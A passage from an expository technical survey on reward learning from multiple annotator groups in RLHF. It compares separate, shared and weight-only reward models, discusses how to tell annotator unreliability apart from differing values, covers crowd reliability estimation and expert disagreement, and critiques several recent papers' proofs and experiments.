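Before anyone gives feedback, the robot explores for 50,000 to 100,000 steps, with a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited, so that the teachers will have varied clips to compare. Then, in each round of training, every teacher compares 200 to 500 pairs of clips, and the system updates that teacher's reward model. The system also recalculates the reward of every step in its store of past experience, a procedure called relabelling, so that the policies don't train on outdated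 rewards. Six policies then train on the store, each maximising a different weighted sum of the teachers' rewards, and add their new experience to it.

On the cheetah, leaving out relabelling lowered returns modestly, while giving each policy its own store lowered them most. But all the clips come from the initial exploration, so the teachers never compare the behaviour of the trained policies. If a reward model is wrong about that behaviour, no later answer directly corrects it.

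In the main experiments, the system receives group labels and also each teacher's profile, such as weights of 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on energy. Each question specifies weights close to the profile, such as 0.68 or 0.53 on speed, and the teacher picks the better clip under those weights. Varying the weights helps the reward model separate speed from energy. A program can answer such questions exactly, but few people could. Adikari and colleagues also ran the cheetah task without profiles, using ordinary reward models that output a single score. The policies still improved steadily for both teachers, though with lower returns and more variation between runs. Of all their simulations, this one is closest to learning from people's group-labelled comparisons.

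### Separate rewards against averaged and pooled ones

Adikari and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones. One trains a single policy on a pooled reward model. The other, averaging, learns a separate reward model for each teacher, as LEMUR does, but trains a single policy on the mean of the rewards. Both simpler methods had flat learning curves and poor returns on all four tasks.

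They attribute this to collapsing conflicting feedback into a single score. For averaging, their other results point to a different cause. When they trained all six of LEMUR's cheetah policies on one fixed combination of the teachers' rewards, which gave most weight to the lowest, the returns were comparable to those from six different combinations, so a single score can work. The averaging method, by contrast, has only one policy, which cannot draw on the experience of five others. The scoring also favours a set of policies, since each teacher's result comes from the policy that suits that teacher best.

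A fairer comparison is with PbMORL, which also trains six policies here. Mu, Luan and Jia introduced it in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and designed it for a single teacher who can judge any pair of clips under any weights. Each comparison consists of two clips, the weights $w$ and the teacher's choice. One network outputs a vector $\hat r$ with a reward for each objective, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts the choice from the weighted sum $w^\top \hat r$. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy improves on it for one objective without doing worse on another. Mu and colleagues proved that a perfect teacher who answers under every weighting reveals every Pareto-optimal policy that some weighting would select. If the teacher judges one objective at a time, the answers also reveal those that no weighting selects.

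Adikari and colleagues adapted PbMORL to several teachers by feeding all their choices into a single network. They measured each set of policies by its hypervolume, which is the volume of all combinations of returns above a fixed reference point that at least one policy in the set matches or beats. They also measured how closely the learned rewards' ranking of individual states agreed with the true rewards' ranking, where 1 means perfect agreement.

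| Task | Hypervolume, LEMUR | Hypervolume, PbMORL | Rank agreement, LEMUR | Rank agreement, PbMORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft (MO-LunarLander) | 11,000 | 10,900 | – | – |
| Hopping on one leg (MO-Hopper) | 3.67 million | 2.27 million | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Running (MO-Cheetah) | 48.6 million | 49.0 million | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Closing a drawer (MO-MetaWorld) | 2.40 million | 3.03 million | 0.52 | 0.23 |

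Separate reward models clearly did better on hopping. On the other three tasks, the hypervolumes were within one standard deviation of each other, even on the drawer task, where the separate models were more accurate.

The gap on hopping is more likely to reflect how Adikari and colleagues set up or trained the pooled network than a general drawback of sharing. They attribute the result to the pooled network having to average conflicting labels, but their scripted teachers satisfy the shared-objectives assumption exactly, because each teacher's reward is a weighted sum of the same components. A network given the weights behind each choice could fit both teachers without conflict, and would have twice as much data as a network trained on one teacher.

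Training separate reward models took fairly little feedback. The default for the cheetah was 3,900 comparisons per teacher. When Adikari and colleagues varied this number from 260 to 5,200, more feedback improved and sped up learning, but 260 comparisons were enough for adequate policies on both objectives. Performance also remained reasonably good when they reversed up to 15% of the answers. With three or four teachers, the policies came close to those trained on the true rewards. Each new teacher requires a new reward model and a full set of answers, so four teachers at the default rate would make 15,600 comparisons.

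Two of the paper's authors also served as teachers in a test of LEMUR with human feedback. Each made 200 comparisons in under 30 minutes. One was told to prefer fast running, and the other was told to prefer calm, low-effort movement. Training on one teacher's choices alone produced long, bounding strides, and training on the other's produced a low crouch. LEMUR produced a gait that balanced the two. The test shows that the method can work with human answers, but it reveals little about groups that really disagree, because the instructions created the disagreement.

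A few hundred comparisons can be enough for the cheetah because its reward depends only on speed and energy. The quality of a chatbot's answer may depend on hundreds of features, in which case training a separate model for each group requires far more data from every group.

### Estimating a shared space

Zhong and colleagues reduce that need through their assumption of a common low-dimensional space. With $d$ features, group $m$ has reward parameters $\theta_m = U a_m$, where the $r$ columns of the matrix $U$ span the space and $a_m$ holds the group's $r$ coordinates in it. Let $x_{m,i}$ be the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected answer in the group's $i$-th comparison. With $M$ groups and $n$ comparisons from each, the estimator minimises

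$$-\frac{1}{Mn}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(x_{m,i}^\top U a_m\big)$$

over $U$ and all the $a_m$ at once. Every group's comparisons help to determine $U$, whereas each group's coordinates depend mainly on its own. The guarantee applies to the exact minimum, which ordinary training may not find because the loss is not convex in $U$ and the coordinates jointly.

Zhong and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every group's error is at most a constant times

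$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(r^2+\frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M}+\log\frac{M}{\delta}\Big)}.$$

The error here is the root-mean-square error in the reward differences for the group's own comparisons. The $r^2$ term comes from locating the group within the shared space, and it shrinks only as that group supplies more comparisons. The term with $d$ comes from finding the space itself, and it is divided by $M$ because all the groups contribute to finding it. The logarithm appears because the guarantee must hold for all groups at once.

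For a separate fit, the corresponding bound has roughly $d$ in place of the whole bracket. With 1,000 features, three shared dimensions and a $\delta$ of 5%, that term is about 1,000 for a separate fit. For the shared fit, the bracket is about 6,200 with ten groups, 640 with a hundred and 80 with a thousand. If the hidden constants are similar, the guarantee for sharing is better only when there are more than about 60 groups. Sharing doesn't necessarily do harm with ten groups, since the bound is only an upper limit and the shared model still has fewer than a third as many parameters.

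The theorem also requires $n$ to be much larger than $d$, so in this example every group must supply well over 1,000 comparisons, which is already enough to fit a usable model for that group alone. It assumes that all groups supply the same number of comparisons, so the guarantee doesn't cover a small group alongside a large one, where sharing would help most.

The comparisons must also include differences in every feature whose importance is being learned. If a cooking website never shows two recipes that differ in cost, no number of comparisons will reveal how much anyone cares about cost. The groups' preferences, taken together, must also vary along every shared dimension. If all the groups care about speed and flavour in nearly the same proportions, the data determine that one mixture well but provide little information about speed and flavour separately.

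For the final policy, coverage of the best answers matters too. Zhong and colleagues measure it by

$$C^* = \max_m \big\|\Sigma_m^{-1/2}\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(s,\pi^*(s))]\big\|,$$

where $\phi(s,\pi^*(s))$ is the feature vector of the best policy's answer to request $s$, and $\Sigma_m$ is the average of $x_{m,i}x_{m,i}^\top$ over the group's comparisons. $C^*$ is large when the best answers have features that rarely varied in some group's comparisons. The bound on the policy's shortfall is $C^*$ times the bound on the reward error. Because of the maximum, poor coverage in a single group weakens the guarantee for all of them.

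### When one group is much smaller

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) considers groups of unequal size. It starts from MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method that fits a separate reward model to each group and trains the policy for the group with the lowest reward. If that group is small, the policy depends most on the least reliable reward model.

With a separate model for each group, the error bound for a group with $N_u$ comparisons is proportional to $\sqrt{d/N_u}$, where $d$ is the number of features, apart from a small term for the confidence level. If a minority supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, its bound is about ten times the majority's. With 1,000 features, 100 comparisons also leave at least 900 directions in the parameter space undetermined. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on film reviews, the minority's results came close to the majority's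 only when the minority made up about 20% of the data.

To address this, they write each group's parameters as $\theta_u = B w_u$. The columns of $B$ represent $K$ traits common to everyone, and $w_u$ contains non-negative weights that sum to one. This is the weighted-average form of the shared-objectives assumption, except that the traits are unnamed and learned from overall choices. In the network, a frozen language model feeds a shared linear layer, followed by a separate output for each group.

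Mukherjee and colleagues state that every group's error then falls in proportion to $\sqrt{d/N}$, where $N$ counts everybody's comparisons. This can't be true in general, because nothing determines the weights of a group that has supplied no comparisons, however much data the others provide. The proof bounds the total of the groups' errors, each measured on that group's own comparisons. It then uses this total as a bound on one group's error over everyone's comparisons, which does not follow. The bound of Zhong and colleagues avoids the problem because its $r^2/n$ term depends on the group's own data.

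Mukherjee and colleagues' result on sample complexity, the number of comparisons that is enough for a given accuracy, relies on the same bound. For a policy whose value to the worst-off group is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, the number that is enough grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, as it does for a single group, or roughly as $1/\Delta^4$, whichever is larger. $\Delta$ measures how clearly the worst-off group stands out, and halving it multiplies the $1/\Delta^4$ term by 16.

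The method identifies the worst-off group as the one whose own best policy is the most random. But adding a constant to all of a group's rewards can change which group is worst off without changing any group's best policy. The theorem therefore does not establish how much data the method needs. Finding the worst-off group still plausibly takes more data when two groups are nearly tied.

The experiments use simulated groups and small language models. In the film-review task, the majority wants short text, while the minority puts 70% of its weight on positive sentiment and 30% on brevity. In a school mathematics task, both groups put 20% on a correct answer. The majority puts the other 80% on brevity, and the minority puts it on detailed, Socratic explanation. The win rate is the percentage of cases in which the trained policy's answer gets a higher true score from the minority than the answer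 of a policy trained on the true rewards.

| Minority's share of the data | Film reviews, separate models | Film reviews, shared layer | Mathematics, separate models | Mathematics, shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.4% | 25.3% | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| 5% | 25.2% | 26.0% | 4.9% | 25.3% |
| 10% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| 15% | – | – | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 31.5% | 31.7% | 22.8% |

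The reported gain of up to 20% comes from the mathematics task with a 5% minority, where the minority's win rate rose by 20.4 percentage points and the majority's fell from 30.4% to 9.5%. The separate models did much worse there than with a 1% minority, although they had five times as much minority data. A shortage of data can't explain that, so variation between training runs probably contributed. Separate models served the minority better when its share was 15% or 20%.

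A third experiment used dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. The minority cared only about helpfulness, while the majority gave helpfulness 30% of the weight and harmlessness 70%. The shared layer raised the minority's win rate from 33% to 34% when the minority's share was 1%, and from 30% to 32% when it was 10%. These gains are smaller than might be expected, given that both groups value helpfulness. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that the minority was not the worst-off group here, so the policy was not trained mainly for its benefit.

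It is also unclear why the shared layer helps. Each experiment has two groups, and the shared layer has 2 traits for film reviews and dialogue and 16 for mathematics. When there are at least as many traits as groups, $B$ can contain each group's separate parameters as columns. If the language model is frozen, the best-fitting shared model therefore makes the same predictions as the best-fitting separate ones. Any improvement must then come from how training proceeds, for example if the majority's comparisons shape the shared layer before the minority's output settles. Testing the statistical argument would require more groups than traits.

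### Learning only the weights

Xiong and Singh share still more. Under their shared-objectives assumption, a group's comparisons need to reveal only its weights, if its exponent $p$ is known. Given two answers, each group reports the objective on which they differ most and says which answer is better on that objective. The preferred answer provides data for the objective's reward model, while the choice of objective provides evidence about the weights. The probability of naming objective $i$ is

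$$P(i) = \frac{\exp\big(\alpha_i\,|r_i(y_1)-r_i(y_2)|\big)}{\sum_{k}\exp\big(\alpha_k\,|r_k(y_1)-r_k(y_2)|\big)}.$$

This is a softmax, which turns any set of scores into probabilities. A group is more likely to name an objective if it gives that objective a large weight or if the answers differ greatly on it.

Recall answers X and Y from the previous section, which differ by 0.4 on helpfulness and 0.5 on harmlessness. A group with weights (0.8, 0.2) has scores of $0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.32$ and $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.10$, so it names helpfulness with probability $\sigma(0.22) \approx 0.555$. A group with weights (0.3, 0.7) does so with probability 0.443. To recover the helpfulness weight $\alpha$ from the observed frequency $f$, we solve

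$$0.4\alpha - 0.5(1-\alpha) = \log\frac{f}{1-f}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha = \frac{0.5+\log\frac{f}{1-f}}{0.9}.$$

A frequency of 55.5% gives $\alpha \approx 0.80$, the correct value. With many different pairs, a developer would choose the weights that maximise the sum of the log-probabilities of all the reports. Xiong and Singh's printed formula sums the probabilities instead. In this example it would give $\alpha = 1$ rather than 0.8, so the missing logarithm is presumably a slip.

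For X and Y, naming an objective gives as much information about $\alpha$ as an overall choice, since the log-odds of choosing X are also $0.4\alpha - 0.5(1-\alpha)$. Naming an objective gives more information when one answer is better on both objectives. If X led by 0.4 on helpfulness and by 0.5 on harmlessness, the log-odds of choosing it would be $0.5 - 0.1\alpha$, which hardly depends on $\alpha$, but the log-odds of naming helpfulness would still be $0.9\alpha - 0.5$.

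The weights are still hard to estimate when reward differences are small. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the chance of naming helpfulness rises only from 38% to 60%. With 100 reports on this pair, the standard error of $\alpha$ is about 0.22 when the true value is 0.8, and reducing it to 0.05 takes about 2,000 reports. If both reward differences were ten times as large, 100 reports would give a standard error of about 0.04.

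The formula also has no parameter for carelessness. People who name an objective at random would pick helpfulness half the time. The estimate would then be $\alpha \approx 0.56$, as if they had nearly balanced priorities. A developer could check for this by repeating some questions, or by seeing whether the fitted weights predict which objective people name for new pairs.

The convergence theorems of Xiong and Singh include this estimation step. For the goal of satisfying all groups at once, which is one of several they consider, the policy's shortfall decreases as $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds of feedback. The proof requires the best policy's answers to differ from the reference model's by some minimum amount on every objective. For example, if no two answers differ in humour, people have no reason to name it, however much they value it. The guarantee weakens as the minimum difference shrinks.

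The theorems do not test the estimates empirically, and the practical version of Xiong and Singh's algorithm takes the weights as given. When they compared it with other methods on harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, they set the weights themselves, from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.1). Those results show how well a policy can be optimised for known weights, but not whether the weights could be estimated from people's reports.

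### How much data justifies a separate model?

A rough calculation shows how much data a group needs before a separate model is worth fitting. When choices are close to even, fitting $k$ parameters to $n$ comparisons gives a mean squared error of about $4k/n$ in the predicted log-odds, if $n$ is well above $k$. With 1,000 features and three objectives whose rewards are already known, a separate model has 1,000 parameters to fit, while a model that learns only the weights has two.

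Now suppose the objectives do not quite suit the group, so that even the best weights leave a typical error of 0.5 in the log-odds. An error of that size turns a true probability of 50% into a prediction of 62%. The separate model becomes more accurate when

$$\frac{4000}{n} < 0.25 + \frac{8}{n},$$

which requires about 16,000 comparisons from that group. Below that number, the slightly wrong objectives give better predictions. The threshold would be much lower with fewer features, or if the objectives fitted the group badly.

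For a group with a few hundred comparisons of chatbot answers, learning only the weights is therefore the most realistic choice, and the developer should prefer pairs that differ clearly on the objectives. An unnamed shared space works better with dozens of groups or more, each with perhaps a few thousand comparisons, and no feedback on separate objectives. Separate models make sense when every group has tens of thousands of comparisons or when the reward is as simple as the cheetah's.

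Whichever model developers choose, they should report its accuracy on held-out comparisons separately for each group. If a minority supplies 1% of the comparisons, a shared model could get all of them wrong and lose only one percentage point of overall accuracy. A shared model also still needs data from a group to learn what only that group values. In the film-review experiment, the majority's choices could help to estimate the minority's taste for brevity, but they carried no direct information about its taste for positive reviews. To learn that, a developer has to collect more comparisons from the minority.

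## Does a disagreement come from expertise or from values?

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) notes that annotators and researchers disagreed on 23% to 37% of comparisons in three RLHF projects from 2020 to 2022. A rate of 30% could mean either that two people want the same thing but each picks the better answer only 82% of the time, or that both always pick what they want but want different things in 30% of cases. Separate reward models would reproduce the disagreement in both cases without explaining it. A developer should give more weight to people who make fewer mistakes if mistakes cause the disagreement, but the same weighting suppresses somebody's preferences if people want different things.

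### Unreliable choices and opposite choices

Suppose first that all annotators have the same reward function $r$ and differ only in reliability. The usual model gives annotator $j$ a rationality parameter $\lambda_j \ge 0$, which multiplies the reward difference:

$$P_j(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(\lambda_j\,(r(y_1)-r(y_2))\big).$$

If the rewards of two outputs differ by 1, an expert with $\lambda = 3$ picks the better one 95% of the time and a novice with $\lambda = 0.5$ picks it 62% of the time. An annotator with $\lambda = 0$ chooses at random. Comparisons determine only the ratios between annotators' $\lambda$ values, because doubling every reward and halving every $\lambda$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The name given to $\lambda$ is also a little misleading, since haste or a badly worded question can lower it as much as poor judgement can.

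Now suppose the rewards differ. A third annotator is as consistent as the expert but has different preferences. The table gives each person's chance of choosing the first output in each of three pairs.

| Pair | Expert's reward difference | Expert | Novice with the same reward | Consistent annotator with a different reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 95% | 62% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 82% | 56% | 82% |
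| 3 | −0.5 | 18% | 44% | 82% |

The novice's choice rates are closer to 50% than the expert's but on the same side of it, while the third annotator's are on the opposite side from the expert's for pairs 1 and 3. Log-odds make the test more precise. If only reliability differs, the novice's log-odds are one sixth of the expert's on every pair, so plotting one against the other gives a straight line through the origin.

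A group's average can hide consistent disagreement within it. Suppose 63% of a group choose like the expert on pair 1 and the other 37% make the opposite choice just as consistently. The group picks the first output 62% of the time, just as a group of novices would. A developer can distinguish the two groups by asking each person twice, preferably with an equivalent pair the second time so that people can't repeat their answer from memory. Novices would give the same answer twice 53% of the time, compared with 91% for members of the divided group.

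Using a single $\lambda$ for each person limits the test, as Liu and colleagues point out, because someone may be reliable on one kind of request and not on another. Newer models let $\lambda$ vary with the type of request or the annotator's background. A consistent reversal also doesn't prove a difference in values. Someone who believes that antibiotics cure colds will reliably prefer the wrong medical advice, even though they want the same outcome as the doctor.

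### When ignorance looks like indifference

Suppose a coding assistant offers two programs. Program A leads by 2 on readability, and program B leads by 4 on security. A programmer who can judge both objectives and gives each a weight of ½ has a reward difference of $0.5 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 4 = -1$. With $\lambda = 1$, this programmer picks A 27% of the time.

A novice has the same weights and the same $\lambda$ but cannot see the security flaw in A. Only readability affects the novice's choice, so the reward difference is +1 and the novice picks A 73% of the time. A security engineer sees the flaw but is writing a script to run once, and gives security no weight. The engineer's reward difference is +2, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ the engineer also picks A 73% of the time.

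The novice and the engineer have the same log-odds for every pair of programs. If $\Delta_f$ is the difference in readability, the novice's log-odds are $1 \times 0.5\,\Delta_f$ and the engineer's are $0.5 \times 1\,\Delta_f$. No number of comparisons can distinguish these two people, because a person's $\lambda$ is not known in advance. The same difficulty arises in medicine, where a patient who prefers the simpler of two treatment plans may not know that it combines two drugs that are dangerous together.

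Partial ignorance has a milder effect. If the novice perceived a quarter of each difference in security, the fitted weight on security would be 0.2 instead of 0.5. An assistant trained on such choices would write readable but insecure programs. The engineer would be content with these programs, but the novice would object after learning about the flaw.

The most direct other way to separate the two is to inform people and ask again. A developer could demonstrate the attack that A allows and B prevents. The novice's rate of choosing A should then fall from 73% to 27%, while the engineer's should stay the same, and a dozen such pairs would usually show the difference. The demonstration might also change people's choices by suggesting which answer the developer wants. To check, the developer could show other annotators an equally prominent note about something trivial, such as the length of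 the file names, and see whether their choices change as much.

It also helps to ask people which program is more secure before giving any warning. Someone who answers correctly but ignores security in overall choices probably doesn't care about it. Someone who answers at random lacks the knowledge to judge, and may or may not care about security after learning more.

Explanations can help if they mention the objective. "A is easier to follow" fits both people, whereas "the flaw doesn't matter because I'll run this once" fits only the engineer. But people may also make up reasons after choosing. Outcomes arrive late and settle only factual questions. If an attacker later breaks into A, we learn that A was insecure, but to learn how much the user cares about security, we have to ask whether they would now choose differently.

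### Estimating reliability without an answer key

When a question does have a right answer, a developer can estimate each annotator's reliability without knowing it. The classic method comes from medical records. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the error rates of individual observers when the patient's true condition is unavailable. The manual for Stan, a statistical programming language, gives the likelihood in a form equivalent to

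$$p(y \mid \theta,\pi)=\prod_{i}\sum_{k}\pi_k\prod_{j}\theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}.$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of cases whose true category is $k$, and $\theta_{j,k,y}$ is the chance that observer $j$ reports $y$ when the truth is $k$. Each observer therefore has a table of error rates. For example, one doctor might often miss an illness but rarely diagnose it in a healthy patient.

The fitting procedure starts from a guess at the true categories, such as the majority report. It estimates each observer's error rates from that guess, then uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each category. It repeats these two steps until the estimates converge. Dawid and Skene describe it as "slow but sure". *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* applies the model and its extensions to anaesthetists' ratings of patients' health, to combine the ratings and identify the kinds of errors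 each anaesthetist makes.

For comparisons, the two categories can be coded as +1 ("the first is better") and −1 ("the second is better"). If annotators err independently and annotator $j$ has accuracy $q_j$, the average product of two people's answers is $(2q_i-1)(2q_j-1)$. With an expert at 95% and two novices at 62%, this product averages 0.222 for the expert with either novice and 0.060 for the two novices. Then $0.222^2/0.060 \approx 0.82$, and its square root, about 0.91, is the expert's $2q-1$, which gives back the accuracy of 95%. The square root could also be negative, so the method needs the further assumption that most annotators are right more often than wrong.

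The best way to combine such answers is to weight each annotator's vote by $\log(q_j/(1-q_j))$. The expert's weight is 3 and a novice's is 0.5, so one expert counts as much as six novices. Someone who is right only 5% of the time gets a weight of −3, so their vote for one option counts as strong evidence for the other. This is sensible if they misread the instructions, but if they have different values, the method counts their votes in favour of what they reject.

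*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) applies a faster method related to this one to simulated robots. This faster method computes the covariance between each pair of users' answers, then gives each user a number so that multiplying any two users' numbers comes as close as possible to their covariance. These numbers are the users' weights in the vote.

They simulated 100 crowds at each of three sizes (7, 11 and 15 users) comparing clips of a walking robot. Most users had error rates between 15% and 40%. The weighted vote made fewer errors than a simple majority in about 90% of crowds, usually by no more than 4 percentage points. It helped most where users differed most in reliability. It also made fewer errors than the best single user in nearly every crowd. In one crowd where weighting reduced errors by about 4 points, robots trained on the weighted votes earned more reward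 than robots trained on majority votes in all three tasks.

All of those users shared one reward. In another experiment, 11 users wanted a hopping robot to move forward quickly and four wanted it to jump high. The users' weights separated the two groups, with the boundary near zero. When the groups had 110 and 40 users, a standard clustering procedure found them from the weights alone. Voting separately within each inferred group then gave error rates of about 0% for the majority and 1% for the minority.

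The separation depended on which clips the users compared. After further training, the robot's faster runs also had higher jumps, so the two groups gave the same answers and the procedure found only one cluster. Failing to find a minority may so mean only that the comparisons never required a trade-off. The experiment also included no careless users. Their weights would lie near zero too, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can distinguish carelessness from moderate disagreement. The method needs every user to answer every comparison, and Chhan and colleagues have not tried it with people.

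### Choosing whom to ask

If annotators differ in reliability and cost, a developer can also choose whom to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) assumes that each teacher's rationality is known in advance. Freedman and colleagues add costs and the option not to ask anyone. At each step, their system either acts and earns a reward it cannot observe, or pays a teacher to compare two items. It tracks the probability of each possible reward function and plans several steps ahead.

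The most reliable teacher is not always the most informative. For a reward gap $\Delta$, the information that one answer gives about the size of the gap is

$$\lambda^2\,\sigma(\lambda\Delta)\,\big(1-\sigma(\lambda\Delta)\big).$$

When two items differ in value by 1, one comparison by the expert ($\lambda = 3$) gives a Fisher information of 0.41 about that gap, and one by the novice ($\lambda = 0.5$) gives 0.06. For a teacher at $\lambda = 50$ the information is practically zero, because that teacher practically always picks the better item, so the choices don't show how much better the item is. For this gap, the most informative $\lambda$ is about 2.4.

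Freedman and colleagues tested the system on 20 simulated tasks in which it recommends conference papers to a student and can ask three professors for advice. The professors' rationality parameters $\lambda$ were 0, 0.01 and 50. The system learned the rewards more accurately and earned more when it could choose which professor to ask than when it got a random one. However, two of the three professors answered almost at random. At $\lambda = 0.01$, estimating the difference between two rewards with a standard error of 1 takes about 40,000 answers, and each run had only 1,000 steps. The simpler strategies it was compared with, which asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped, relied on the professor with $\lambda = 0.01$. The results therefore show that avoiding useless teachers helps, but they give less evidence about how to choose among moderately good ones.

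The parameters $\lambda_j$ can be estimated from the teachers' judgments. If all teachers judge the same pair, each teacher's log-odds equal $\lambda_j$ times the same gap, so the ratios of the log-odds give the teachers' relative reliabilities. In a simulation with two teachers whose $\lambda_j$ were 0.01 and 1, the estimates had a mean squared error of 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. This is accurate enough to identify a useless teacher, but not to make fine distinctions.

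All this assumes that the teachers share one reward. A teacher who wants something else would look unreliable, so the system would seldom ask them again. Freedman and colleagues warn that biased estimates of rationality could exclude certain groups in this way, and suggest auditing the estimates and setting fair limits on how questions are distributed.

### Correcting for how people use a rating scale

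Differences in how people use a rating scale can also look like disagreement. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) models annotator $j$'s rating as $a_j\hat r + b_j$ plus noise, where $\hat r$ is the score from a shared reward model. The slope $a_j$ measures how widely the person spreads out their ratings, and the offset $b_j$ measures how generous they are.

A line fitted to a few ratings is unreliable, so the method pulls each person's estimate towards the population average, which statisticians call shrinkage. The weight on the person's own estimate is $\tau^2/(\tau^2+V_j)$, where $\tau^2$ is the true variance between people and $V_j$ is the sampling variance of that person's estimate. If someone's own slope is 2, the average is 1, $\tau^2$ is 0.25 and $V_j$ is 0.75, then the weight is 0.25 and the corrected slope is 1.25.

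For 1,394 annotators in PRISM, who rated answers from 0 to 100, fitting one line for everybody gave a typical error of 25.5 points. Fitting a separate line for each person reduced the error to 23.7, and shrinkage reduced it further to 23.3, which is 8.58% lower than with the common line. Most of this gain came from accounting for how generously each person rated, since correcting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46% and correcting only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%.

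A correction with positive slopes, like the differences in strictness discussed earlier, does not change the order of the answers, and accuracy in predicting choices was 68.34% with or without it. The method therefore cannot represent an annotator who prefers the opposite answer. Raj attributes the variation in slopes mainly to differing values, but a flat slope could equally mean that someone uses a narrow part of the scale, judges poorly or cares about something the shared score leaves out.

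Shrinkage improved predictions for 71.9% of people and worsened them for 28.1%. It changes estimates most for people who gave few ratings. If a minority contributed little data, the method may treat the minority's real differences as noise. Raj recommends checking such annotators separately.

### When the experts disagree

Weighting experts more heavily helps most when experts agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising with the rating guide and discussing their differences. Each then rated every response on eight five-point scales, for qualities such as empathy and correctness.

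Agreement was poor on all eight. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that reflects differences between the responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses concerning hallucinations and suicidal thoughts.

The lowest figure was for boundaries, meaning how clearly the chatbot conveys its limits. One psychiatrist, C, gave 92% of the responses a 2. Another, A, gave 170 responses a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. Interviews showed that C gave high marks only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, while A was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be a therapist. More training in psychiatry would not settle which standard a chatbot should meet.

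Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled rather than measurement error. The interviews support this well for boundaries, but the evidence is weaker for the other scales. The correlation they report falls when one person is consistently stricter than another, which wouldn't affect pairwise comparisons. They also interpret a negative Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries as a sign that one psychiatrist scored low where another scored high. However, a constant difference in strictness can also produce a negative alpha, and the positive intraclass correlation suggests that the scores rose and fell together slightly. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so we don't know how often they would have given the same response a different score.

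In the interviews, one psychiatrist said that raters have to imagine who is receiving the response, and may imagine different people. Raters with the same skill and values could therefore still disagree. Supplying the user's history might remove some of that disagreement.

Other studies of therapy also find low agreement. In *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (2026), experts chose the response a model had selected, one of its alternatives or neither, and their agreement was close to chance. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), experts rated simulated counselling sessions in Japanese. The intraclass correlation for a single expert was 0.20 to 0.26 on four scales and 0.03 on a fifth, which concerned the client's resistance to change. The simulated clients hardly resisted, so the experts had little to judge on that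 scale.

Averaging over more experts makes such ratings more stable. If one expert's reliability is 0.23, the average of nine has a reliability of about 0.73. But a stable average isn't necessarily correct. If the experts hold different standards, another panel with the same mix of standards would produce the same compromise, which might match nobody's standard.

Experts can agree well on more concrete questions. In *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026), two people with knowledge of the field rated 30 of surgeons' comments to trainees. Their weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.79 for encouragement, 0.76 for whether the trainee could act on the comment and 0.72 for urgency. These estimates are rough because the sample was small, and the interval for encouragement runs from 0.46 to 0.91.

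### Evidence, extension or authority

How much an expert's answer should count depends on why the developer is asking. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. They may extend the designer's judgement to cases the designer has no time to consider. Or they may have authority to decide, as representatives of the public. The examples below are Coyne's.

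| Role | Whose answers should count for more? | What disagreement suggests | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Somebody is wrong | Is this medication dose correct? |
| Evidence about a community's views | Nobody's, if the sample matches the community | The community is divided | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? |
| Extension of the designer's judgement | People who best predict what the designer would say | Somebody has misread the designer | Should the tone be excited or neutral? |
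| Authority | Nobody's on grounds of expertise | The panel has a dispute to settle | Should a chatbot say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer? |

The last example shows that even when a question has a factual answer, someone with authority may still have to decide whether the chatbot should give it.

Weighting annotators by reliability suits evidence about facts. It also suits extension if "reliable" means close to the designer. When OpenAI developed InstructGPT in 2022, it said it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences, and it screened out most applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. The same screening would make a representative panel unrepresentative by removing people whose dissent it is supposed to include. Low agreement is expected when annotators speak for a divided public, although it would be a warning sign if they were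 reporting facts.

Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and deciding which group should answer each one. In the programming example, security engineers could judge which program is safer, and informed users could say how much safety matters to them. The developer would then combine the engineers' scores with the users' weights. The novice would get secure code, and the engineer with the throwaway script would still get the readable version.

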